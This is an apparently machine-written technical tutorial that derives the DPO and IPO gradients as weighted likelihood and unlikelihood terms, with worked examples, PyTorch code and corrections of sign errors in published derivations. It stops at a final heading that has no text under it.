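# Reading preference losses as weighted likelihood and unlikelihood terms

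## Training a language model on preferred and rejected responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to human judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO needs only one stage, with a loss that resembles ordinary classification. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. According to Lambert, several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead on quality, but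 developers keep using DPO because it is simple and lets them test new data quickly.

Related losses, such as Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), use the same pairs of responses with a different formula. Each of these losses can be read as combining a term that pushes up the likelihood of the preferred response with a term that pushes down the likelihood of the rejected one, with a weight that sets the strength of both at each training step. Understanding where the terms and the weight come from requires knowing how a language model scores a response and how the DPO loss is derived.

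### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. Since products of many small numbers are awkward, practitioners work with logarithms (natural ones throughout), which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model π gives

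log π(y|x) = log π(t₁|x) + log π(t₂|x, t₁) + … + log π(tₙ|x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is the sum −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41. The sum does not include the prompt's tokens.

Log-probabilities are never positive, and they fall as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139, which is hard to interpret on its own. Differences are easier to interpret. A rise of 0.69 doubles the probability of a response, whatever its length, and a rise of 2.3 multiplies it by ten.

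### Supervised fine-tuning and one gradient step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. The loss on a prompt x and example response y is −log π(y|x), which is small when the model assigns y a high probability. Pretraining uses the same loss, but SFT applies it to selected prompts and responses.

Training lowers a loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L records, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the loss L rises as that parameter rises. One step moves all the parameters θ a short way in the opposite direction:

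new θ = θ − η∇L,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For SFT the two minus signs cancel, and the step is θ + η∇log π(y|x), a move in the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. Real training averages over a batch of examples, and the optimiser usually rescales the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, ran DPO with the RMSprop optimiser, batches of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth. The plain step is accurate enough for reasoning about directions.

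The last layer of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which the model produces one token and gradient descent acts on the logits. The gradient is π − p, the model's distribution minus the target distribution, so a step with learning rate η changes the logits by η(p − π). Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the training example contains the second. With η = 1, the second logit rises by 0.7. The logits of the other two tokens fall by 0.5 and 0.2 even though neither token is in the example, and the more probable token's logit falls further. The new probabilities are about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15.

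Training changes a network's logits through its parameters, which are shared across all prompts and positions. A step on one response therefore also changes the log-probabilities of other responses.

SFT data contains only responses to imitate. It leaves out mediocre and harmful responses alike, so the model gets no signal that one is worse than the other. Adding more good examples may not fix this. In a summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses alone and found no significant improvement over the starting model. When they trained the same starting model with DPO, GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time.

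### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winner", l for "loser"). In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks the better one, which people often find easier than writing an expert answer themselves. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model judging the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. In data of this kind, both responses may be text that the model being trained would rarely write.

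Turning such choices into a loss takes some assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2, and in general σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Two responses with equal rewards are therefore each preferred with probability 0.5, and when the difference is large, the one with the higher reward is almost certain to be preferred. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change it.

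In RLHF, developers fit a reward model by choosing the rewards that make the recorded judgments most probable. For a single pair, this means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues write that RLHF depends on two approximations. The first is that pointwise rewards can replace pairwise preferences. This fails when a group of judges prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because giving each response a single score puts all the responses in one order. The second is that a reward model remains accurate on text unlike its training data. DPO avoids the second approximation because it has no separate reward model, but it still relies on the first.

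### From a penalised reward to a log-ratio

After fitting the reward, RLHF trains the language model to earn more of it. The model in training is the policy, π. Beside it stands the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training began, usually the SFT model. (Where that model was not available, Rafailov and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.) The objective is to maximise

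average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. Without the KL penalty, the policy could start producing text on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

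The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. For a given prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β = log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ).

The lower half of the last fraction is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values add up to some total Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing it by Z(x) repairs that and leaves behind a constant, −log Z(x), which the policy cannot influence. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

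π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then renormalised. If there are only two responses, with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64 when β = 1, and gives the second more than 99.9% when β = 0.1.

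The formula is hard to use in this direction, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The intractable term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The probability of a human preference then depends only on the log-probabilities of two language models.

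DPO then replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy being trained and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This amounts to fitting a reward model that has the form of a language model. In principle, restricting the reward model to this form loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference gives every response some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref), which differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

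The argument shows which distribution is best when the policy can take any distribution. A network with shared parameters, trained on a finite set of pairs, may learn a different one. The argument also doesn't cover how the policy changes during training.

### The DPO loss and the quantities in it

Four quantities make the loss easier to handle.

The **log-ratio** of a response is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive if training has made the response more likely.

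The **implicit reward** is β times the log-ratio.

The **log-ratio gap**, h, is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's.

The **margin**, m = βh, is the difference between the two implicit rewards.

The DPO loss on one pair is then

L = −log σ(m),

and the loss on a dataset is the average over its pairs. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has h = 0, m = 0 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows.

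The table follows one invented pair with β = 0.1, the default value of Rafailov and colleagues, through two possible outcomes of training.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −42 | −41 | −43 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −38 | −40 | −42 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Log-ratio gap h | 0 | 3 | 3 |
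| Margin m | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under policy A the implicit rewards are +0.1 and −0.2, so the implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is σ(0.3), or 0.57. Yet policy A still finds the rejected response more likely, with a log-probability of −40 against −41 for the chosen one. The margin is positive because the reference favours the rejected response by more, 4 rather than 1. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows this by grouping the same four terms differently, as the policy's log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) minus the same quantity for the reference. For policy A that is −1 − (−4), which is again 3. Published code often uses this second grouping. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reproduces a listing in which "logratios" are differences between chosen and rejected responses under one model, whereas a log-ratio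 in the sense above compares two models on one response.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference. The gap is a sum over tokens, so in responses of several hundred tokens, each token needs to contribute only a little on average.

Policy B has the same gap as policy A and therefore the same loss, although its chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. Neither the loss value nor the derivation from RLHF shows which of these outcomes a training run will approach, so we have to look at the individual steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO, despite its different structure, updates parameters through the gradient of log π just as SFT does, which makes the two comparable step by step. Ren and Sutherland (2025),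 in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this kind of stepwise analysis to study how learning from one example changes a model's predictions on others. For a preference pair, we want to know how one step on −log σ(m) changes the log-probability of each response, and how strongly this pair affects the step compared with the others in the batch.

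## Deriving the two terms and the weight for DPO

The DPO loss depends on the margin m = βh, where h is the log-ratio gap. This gap depends on the policy's two log-probabilities, which depend on the parameters θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is the product of the derivatives at each of these steps.

### The chain rule, line by line

Start from the loss, L = −log σ(m). The derivative of −log z is −1/z, and the derivative of the logistic function is σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). So

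dL/dm = −σ′(m)/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

The margin is β times the gap, so dm/dh = β and

dL/dh = −βσ(−m).

The gap contains four log-probabilities:

h = log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + log π_ref(y_l|x).

The reference model is frozen, so the gradients of its two log-probabilities are zero, and

∇h = ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x).

Multiplying the last two results gives the gradient of the loss on one pair:

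∇L = −βσ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent subtracts η∇L, so one step is

new θ = θ + ηβσ(−m)∇log π(y_w|x) − ηβσ(−m)∇log π(y_l|x).

The first addition, the likelihood term, is an SFT step on the chosen response, scaled by βσ(−m). The second, the unlikelihood term, is an SFT step on the rejected response with the same scaling and the sign reversed. The shared scale βσ(−m) is the pair weight, and σ(−m) alone is the error factor. Rafailov and colleagues label the error factor "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong".

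Each term points in the direction that changes its own response's log-probability fastest. Both log-probabilities depend on the same parameters, so each term also affects the other response. The chosen response's log-probability can therefore fall even though one term pushes it up.

### Two worked pairs

In each of two invented pairs, with β = 0.1, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −60 to the chosen response and −55 to the rejected one. Training has moved the policy in opposite directions on the two pairs.

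| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability, chosen | −58 | −62 |
| Policy log-probability, rejected | −60 | −54 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | +2 | −2 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | −5 | +1 |
| Log-ratio gap h | 7 | −3 |
| Margin m | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Error factor σ(−m) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Pair weight βσ(−m) | 0.033 | 0.057 |

The policy has moved toward the labeled preference on pair 1 and away from it on pair 2, so the weight has fallen from its starting value for pair 1 and risen for pair 2. If both pairs are in the same batch, the gradients of pair 2 get about 1.7 times as much weight as those of pair 1.

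The reference model affects the step only through the error factor. If it had given the responses of pair 1 log-probabilities of −60 and −65 instead, with the policy still at −58 and −60, the gap would be 2 − 5 = −3 and the error factor 0.57. Both gradients would keep their directions, and only their common multiplier would change. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly calls the reference model a "data weight adjuster".

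DPO constrains the policy to stay near the reference more weakly than the KL penalty in RLHF might suggest. No term in the DPO gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference. The pair weight is positive at every finite margin, so a pair keeps pushing the policy in the same direction however far it has moved, though less strongly as the margin grows.

### The error factor as a residual

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of numerical features. It applies σ to a weighted sum of the features to get the predicted probability of "yes". The gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the weights is minus the residual times the features, where the residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

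DPO has the same structure. The label is always 1, meaning the judge preferred y_w. The prediction is σ(m), so the residual is 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m). In place of the features is β times the difference between the two log-probability gradients. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, derives the gradient in this residual form.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which the correspondence is exact. It replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters, so each response has a fixed feature vector, the gradient of its log-probability at the start of training. If δ is the chosen response's feature vector minus the rejected one's, and v is the change in the parameters since the start, the margin m is β times the inner product of v and δ. Each pair then moves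 v along δ with weight βσ(−m), so training is logistic regression on the vectors βδ with every label equal to 1. In a real network the gradients change as the parameters move, so the approximation is good only near the starting parameters.

Because the error factor is a residual, it lies between 0 and 1, so the pair weight never exceeds β, even for a pair that the policy orders very badly. The residual also lets a mislabelled pair have lasting influence. If the policy strongly favours the better response but the label names the other one, the error factor stays close to 1 and the pair keeps a weight close to β.

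When a pair has only one label, its residual never reaches zero at a finite margin, so the pair taken alone always pushes the margin higher. With repeated, conflicting labels, the average push can reach zero. If seven judges out of ten prefer response A to response B, the average push towards A is proportional to 0.7σ(−m) − 0.3σ(m), where m is now the margin of A over B. This simplifies to 0.7 − σ(m), which is zero at a margin of about 0.85.

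A preference pair does not record how strongly the judge preferred the chosen response, and the error factor does not reflect it either, because it depends only on the two models' log-probabilities. A pair with a slightly clumsy rejected response therefore starts with the same weight as a pair with a dangerous one. Lambert means this when he writes that DPO treats every preference pair with equal weight, so his statement is consistent with the weight derived above.

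### Why every pair starts at 0.5

The policy and the reference usually start out identical, so at the first step every margin is zero and every error factor is σ(0) = 0.5. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) documents this identical initialization in the training libraries LLaMA-Factory and TRL, both for runs that start from an SFT checkpoint and for those that start directly from a pretrained model.

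The weights stay close together for a while afterwards. Near zero, σ is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses this line to approximate the error factor as 1/2 − m/4. The approximation gives 0.325 and 0.575 for pairs 1 and 2, and the exact values are 0.332 and 0.574. Early DPO is therefore close to a simpler procedure that raises every chosen log-probability and lowers every rejected one with the same weight, β/2.

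Pan and colleagues regard the uniform start as a waste of data. Their method trains the policy as usual in a first run, then starts a second run from the original SFT model, with the policy from the first run as the reference. When both runs use DPO with the same β, a pair that ended the first run with margin m₁ begins the second with error factor σ(m₁). If pair 1 ended the first run with a margin of 0.7, it would begin the second with an error factor of 0.67. If pair 2 ended with a margin of −0.3, its error factor would begin at 0.43. The second run therefore starts with more weight on the pairs the policy learned in the first run, whereas ordinary DPO puts more weight on the pairs the policy has failed to learn. Pan and colleagues reason that pairs the policy cannot learn may be too difficult or may conflict with the rest of the data.

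### A sign slip in the published derivation

The DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives two versions of the gradient. In the main text, the weight is σ applied to the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, which is σ(−m). The last formula of the derivation in Appendix A.4 reverses the subtraction, so the weight on the same bracket of gradients is σ(m).

The main text is right. The appendix starts from a loss with the two responses swapped inside the logarithm, in effect −log σ(−m), and defines u = −m. The correct gradient of that swapped loss is +βσ(m)[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)], which would train the model to prefer the rejected response. The printed formula reverses the argument of σ but not the bracket, which should also have been reversed, so it is not the gradient of either loss.

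Someone who implemented the printed formula by hand would still raise the likelihood of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones, but with the wrong weights. Pair 1 would get an error factor of 0.67 instead of 0.33, and pair 2 would get 0.43 instead of 0.57. The weight would grow as a pair became better separated and needed less correction. The printed gradient corresponds to minimising −log(1 + eᵐ), which has no lower bound. The two versions agree at m = 0, so a test on an untrained policy would not reveal the mistake.

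The error does not affect training code that defines the loss and lets software differentiate it. *SynPO* (2025), a paper on video captioning, repeats the appendix derivation with the same swap. Lambert gives a line-by-line version with the correct sign. A missing minus sign in front of a formula is a separate issue and may reflect a convention, since some writers give the direction of the update step and others give the gradient of the loss.

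### Holding the weight constant

The gradient suggests a simpler loss that would produce the same step. Compute the pair weight w = βσ(−m) from the current model, treat it as a fixed number, and minimise

L̂ = −w log π(y_w|x) + w log π(y_l|x).

Since w counts as a constant, differentiating L̂ gives −w∇log π(y_w|x) + w∇log π(y_l|x), the DPO gradient. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses this surrogate to split DPO into a positive and a negative component and measure the gradient of each at the same point in training.

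Automatic differentiation software records how each number depends on the parameters and applies the chain rule to the record. "Detaching" a number removes it from the record, so the software treats it as a constant. The following PyTorch code compares the two losses on pair 1.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

beta, ref_w, ref_l = 0.1, -60.0, -55.0

def gap(w, l):
    return (w - ref_w) - (l - ref_l)

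def dpo(w, l):
    return -F.logsigmoid(beta * gap(w, l))

def surrogate(w, l):
    weight = beta * torch.sigmoid(-beta * gap(w, l))
    return -weight.detach() * (w - l)

for loss_fn in (dpo, surrogate):
    w = torch.tensor(-58.0, requires_grad=True)
    l = torch.tensor(-60.0, requires_grad=True)
    loss = loss_fn(w, l)
    loss.backward()
    print(loss.item(), w.grad.item(), l.grad.item())

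# dpo:        0.403  -0.0332  +0.0332
# surrogate: -0.066  -0.0332  +0.0332
```

The surrogate and the DPO loss have different values but the same gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities. These gradients are −w for the chosen response and +w for the rejected one, where w is the pair weight. The surrogate can be negative, and its value is a poor measure of progress because w changes from step to step. The surrogate works only if the code recomputes w at every step; with w fixed, it would have no minimum.

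It is easy to forget to detach the weight w. The software then differentiates w too, which adds a second contribution to the gradient. For pair 2, the gradient on the chosen log-probability should be −0.057, but without detaching it is about −0.077. The same check can be done on a whole network by backpropagating each loss on the same batch and comparing the two gradient vectors. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, should be disabled for this test, and 32-bit arithmetic keeps rounding from hiding a real discrepancy.

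### The two roles of β

β appears in the pair weight twice, as a factor in front and inside σ. In front, it sets the size of the weight, which starts at β/2. Inside, it sets how large the gap must become before the error factor falls. A larger β therefore makes the initial push stronger and the later push weaker.

| Gap h | Error factor, β = 0.1 | Pair weight, β = 0.1 | Error factor, β = 0.5 | Pair weight, β = 0.5 |
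|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.08 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000002 |

At a gap of 5, the two settings happen to give almost the same pair weight. At larger gaps, the weight soon falls close to zero with β = 0.5 but shrinks much more slowly with β = 0.1.

An error factor of 0.05 requires a margin of log 19, or about 2.94. The gap must then be about 29 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 0.1, but only about 6 at β = 0.5. This means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow, relative to the reference, by a factor of 19¹⁰ (about six trillion) at β = 0.1 and 19², or 361, at β = 0.5. Even the larger factor requires an average shift of only 0.07 nats per token when spread over two responses of 200 tokens each. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation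 and 0.1 in their other experiments.

The table also shows how β limits the policy's departure from the reference, even though the loss has no separate term penalizing it. With a large β, the weight on a pair falls close to zero after a small departure, whereas with a small β the policy has to depart much further first.

### What the optimiser does to the weight

With the plain gradient step, the β in front would act like part of the learning rate, and moving from 0.1 to 0.5 would make the first step five times longer. Most training runs use an optimiser that removes this effect. RMSprop divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its recent squares. Adam does the same and also averages the gradient itself, so it moves each parameter by

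η × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by five multiplies the numerator by five and the square root by five, and the step hardly changes. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) works this out for β. If g is the gradient without its leading β, dividing top and bottom by β gives

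η × (average g) / (√(average g²) + ε/β).

β now appears only beside ε. The cancellation starts to fail when β is so small that ε/β rivals the square root, and the paper defines a threshold, β_crit, at which the two are equal and the step has half its normal length. PyTorch's default ε is 10⁻⁸. For a parameter whose typical g is one millionth, β_crit would be 0.01, and at β = 0.1 the step would still have about 91% of its full length.

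The β inside σ does not cancel, because it changes the weights of pairs relative to each other. Let G₁ and G₂ be the bracketed gradient differences for pairs 1 and 2. A batch of just these pairs has a gradient proportional to 0.033G₁ + 0.057G₂. Multiplying both coefficients by ten leaves Adam's step unchanged, but doubling only the first changes the direction of the sum. Adam receives only the sum, so it cannot undo that change. Under Adam, runs with β at 0.1 and 0.5 begin with nearly identical steps because every error factor starts at 0.5. Their steps differ more as the error factors fall at different rates.

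The cancellation has exceptions. Many recipes cap the length of the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, and a larger β makes the gradient hit the cap more often. Running averages also need time to adjust when all the error factors shrink together during training. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999, the average of squared gradients covers about a thousand steps. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports this decay rate for DPO models taken after about 60 steps. In a run that short, the large early gradients still dominate the average, so a general fall in the error factors shortens the later steps.

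### One scalar for all the tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too. Writing the DPO step token by token gives

ηβσ(−m) × [Σ ∇log π(chosen token) − Σ ∇log π(rejected token)],

where each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The pair weight stands outside the bracket. DPO computes one number from the two complete responses and applies it to every token in both. If a rejected solution to a mathematics problem has 300 tokens and goes wrong at one of them, the loss contains nothing to single that token out.

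Tokens can still contribute differently to the gradient. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney". The words "The capital is" follow the same text in both, so their gradients cancel and only the last word contributes. After two responses diverge, the gradients of identical words no longer cancel exactly, because the words follow different text.

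The token gradients also differ in size. In the simple case where gradient descent acts directly on the logits, each step raises the logit of a token in the chosen response in proportion to one minus the token's probability. The logit of a token with probability 0.99 rises by 0.01 times the product of the learning rate and the pair weight, and that of a token with probability 0.1 rises by 0.9 times the same product. For the rejected response the sign is reversed, so the logits of its least likely tokens fall the most.

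Response length also matters, because DPO sums token gradients without averaging them. If the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the unlikelihood term sums eight times as many token gradients as the likelihood term, even though both terms have the same weight.

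## Deriving the weights for IPO and other preference losses

Only the first step of the DPO derivation uses the logistic function. The later steps, in which the reference terms drop out and two log-probability gradients remain, work for any loss that depends on the policy only through the log-ratio gap h. If the loss on a pair is f(h), the chain rule gives

∇L = f′(h) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

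The pair weight is therefore −f′(h), and it multiplies both terms equally. A positive weight pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down. Where f is flat, the weight is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the step. Where f slopes upwards, the weight is negative, so the chosen log-probability is pushed down and the rejected one up.

### One rule for a family of losses

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive this family by treating preference learning as binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses the judge preferred. Many losses exist for that task, and each becomes a preference loss when βh replaces the classifier's score. The logistic loss becomes DPO, the squared loss becomes IPO, and the hinge loss becomes a version of SLiC-HF, an earlier method. With β inside f, the weight is −βf′(βh). Tang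 and colleagues also require f′(0) < 0, so that the first step away from the reference model goes in the right direction.

If f is convex, its slope never decreases, so the weight never grows as the gap widens. The exponential loss e^(−βh) is convex, and its weight βe^(−βh) grows without limit as h becomes more negative, so one badly misordered pair can dominate a batch. The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^(βh))², has weight 2βσ(βh)σ(−βh)². This peaks at βh = −0.69 and shrinks for pairs that are ordered even worse, which limits the influence of a wrong label. Because its weight rises and then falls, the Savage loss isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues list it as convex.

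At large positive gaps they distinguish two groups. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep a positive but shrinking weight, so the gap goes on growing ever more slowly. With the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses, the weight reaches zero at a finite gap, and with the squared loss it then turns negative. (The paper prints the condition for this second group as f′ ≤ 0, which should be f′ ≥ 0.)

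Smooth losses differ little at the start of training. Near h = 0 the weight is approximately −βf′(0) − β²f″(0)h, which is linear in h. For DPO at β = 0.1 this is 0.05 − 0.0025h, which reaches zero at a gap of 20, where the true DPO weight is still 0.012. IPO's weight is linear everywhere, so DPO starts close to IPO with a large target gap, and the two diverge as the gaps grow.

Some preference losses don't reduce to a function of h. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, cover these by giving each response its own coefficient. In their notation one step is

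new θ = θ + η[d_w ∇log π(y_w|x) − d_l ∇log π(y_l|x)],

and for a loss f(h) both coefficients equal −f′(h). Their table puts ten losses into this form. It needs some care, because the paper's convention is to list quantities that training maximises, while the IPO entry is a squared error, which training should minimise. Differentiating that entry as printed gives every IPO weight the wrong sign.

### The IPO loss and its weight

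IPO comes from a different objective, though the steps resemble those for DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider policies that maximise

average of Ψ(probability that the policy's response beats a rival) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The rival response comes from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. τ plays the same role as β in RLHF, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO, named after the identity function, sets Ψ(q) = q. Each response's reward is then its win rate against μ, a number between 0 and 1, so the reward depends on the rivals in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to separate the effect of the sampling distribution from that of the reference model.

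With the win rate as the reward, the formula for the optimal policy implies a gap between any two responses of

h = (win rate of y − win rate of y′)/τ.

A preference dataset contains individual judgments and no win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that regressing h on the judgments gives the same optimum. For a pair (y, y′) the regression target is 1/τ if the judge preferred y and 0 if the judge preferred y′. Each recorded pair can enter in both orders, once with target 1/τ and once with target 0. Reversing the order flips the sign of h, which makes no difference to h². The average of the two squared errors is

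½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, so the loss is

L = (h − 1/(2τ))², with weight −f′(h) = 1/τ − 2h.

The gap has a finite target, 1/(2τ). The table compares the IPO weight at τ = 0.1 with the DPO weight at β = 0.1.

| Gap h | DPO weight | IPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.033 | −4 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −30 |

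At a gap of 5, the DPO weight still has about three quarters of its starting value, while the IPO weight is zero. Pair 1 from the earlier example has a gap of 7, so the IPO step lowers its chosen log-probability and raises its rejected one, which brings the gap back towards 5. In a batch with pair 2, whose gap is −3, IPO would give pair 1 a weight of −4 and pair 2 a weight of 16.

The top row shows a drawback of IPO, whose weight grows in proportion to the error, while the DPO weight can never exceed β. If a pair is mislabeled, IPO pushes the policy toward the wrong label more strongly the further the policy moves in the correct direction.

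Papers scale the loss differently, so the size of the weight means little until we know which version someone used. The published conference version of the IPO paper multiplies the square by τ, so the weight is 1 − 2τh. With τ = 0.1, that gives 1, 0 and −0.4 at gaps of 0, 5 and 7. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, uses (βh − 1/2)², whose weight is β − 2β²h. Both versions have the same target as the loss above and differ from it only by a constant factor, which Adam largely cancels. Tang and colleagues use (βh − 1)², which moves the target to 1/β. A value of 0.1 therefore means a target gap of 10 in their experiments and 5 in the original paper.

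### What a finite target controls

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says the squared loss keeps the policy close to the reference by discouraging the ratio of two responses' probabilities from moving far from its reference value. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this controls only the ratio, not each response's own probability. The gradient supports this objection. If the log-ratios of a pair are −10 and −15, the gap is 5 and the IPO weight at τ = 0.1 is zero, even though both responses are thousands of times less likely than under the reference.

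Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when the data covers every response the reference can produce, and give a counterexample for data that does not. Suppose there are three possible responses and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities, say 5 to 3. Any policy with that ratio is optimal, whether its three probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 or 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92. A preference dataset for a language model covers a tiny part of the possible responses, so the theorem's condition fails in practice.

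The KL penalty in RLHF also differs from IPO's penalty in which responses it applies to. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of a squared log-ratio penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. IPO applies its squared penalty to the responses in the dataset, which may no longer resemble what the policy generates.

A finite target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a pair with zero IPO loss is still misranked if the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one. The loss reaches zero when the gap between them has narrowed from 10 to 5, so the rejected response is still more likely under the policy.

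### The argument about near-deterministic preferences

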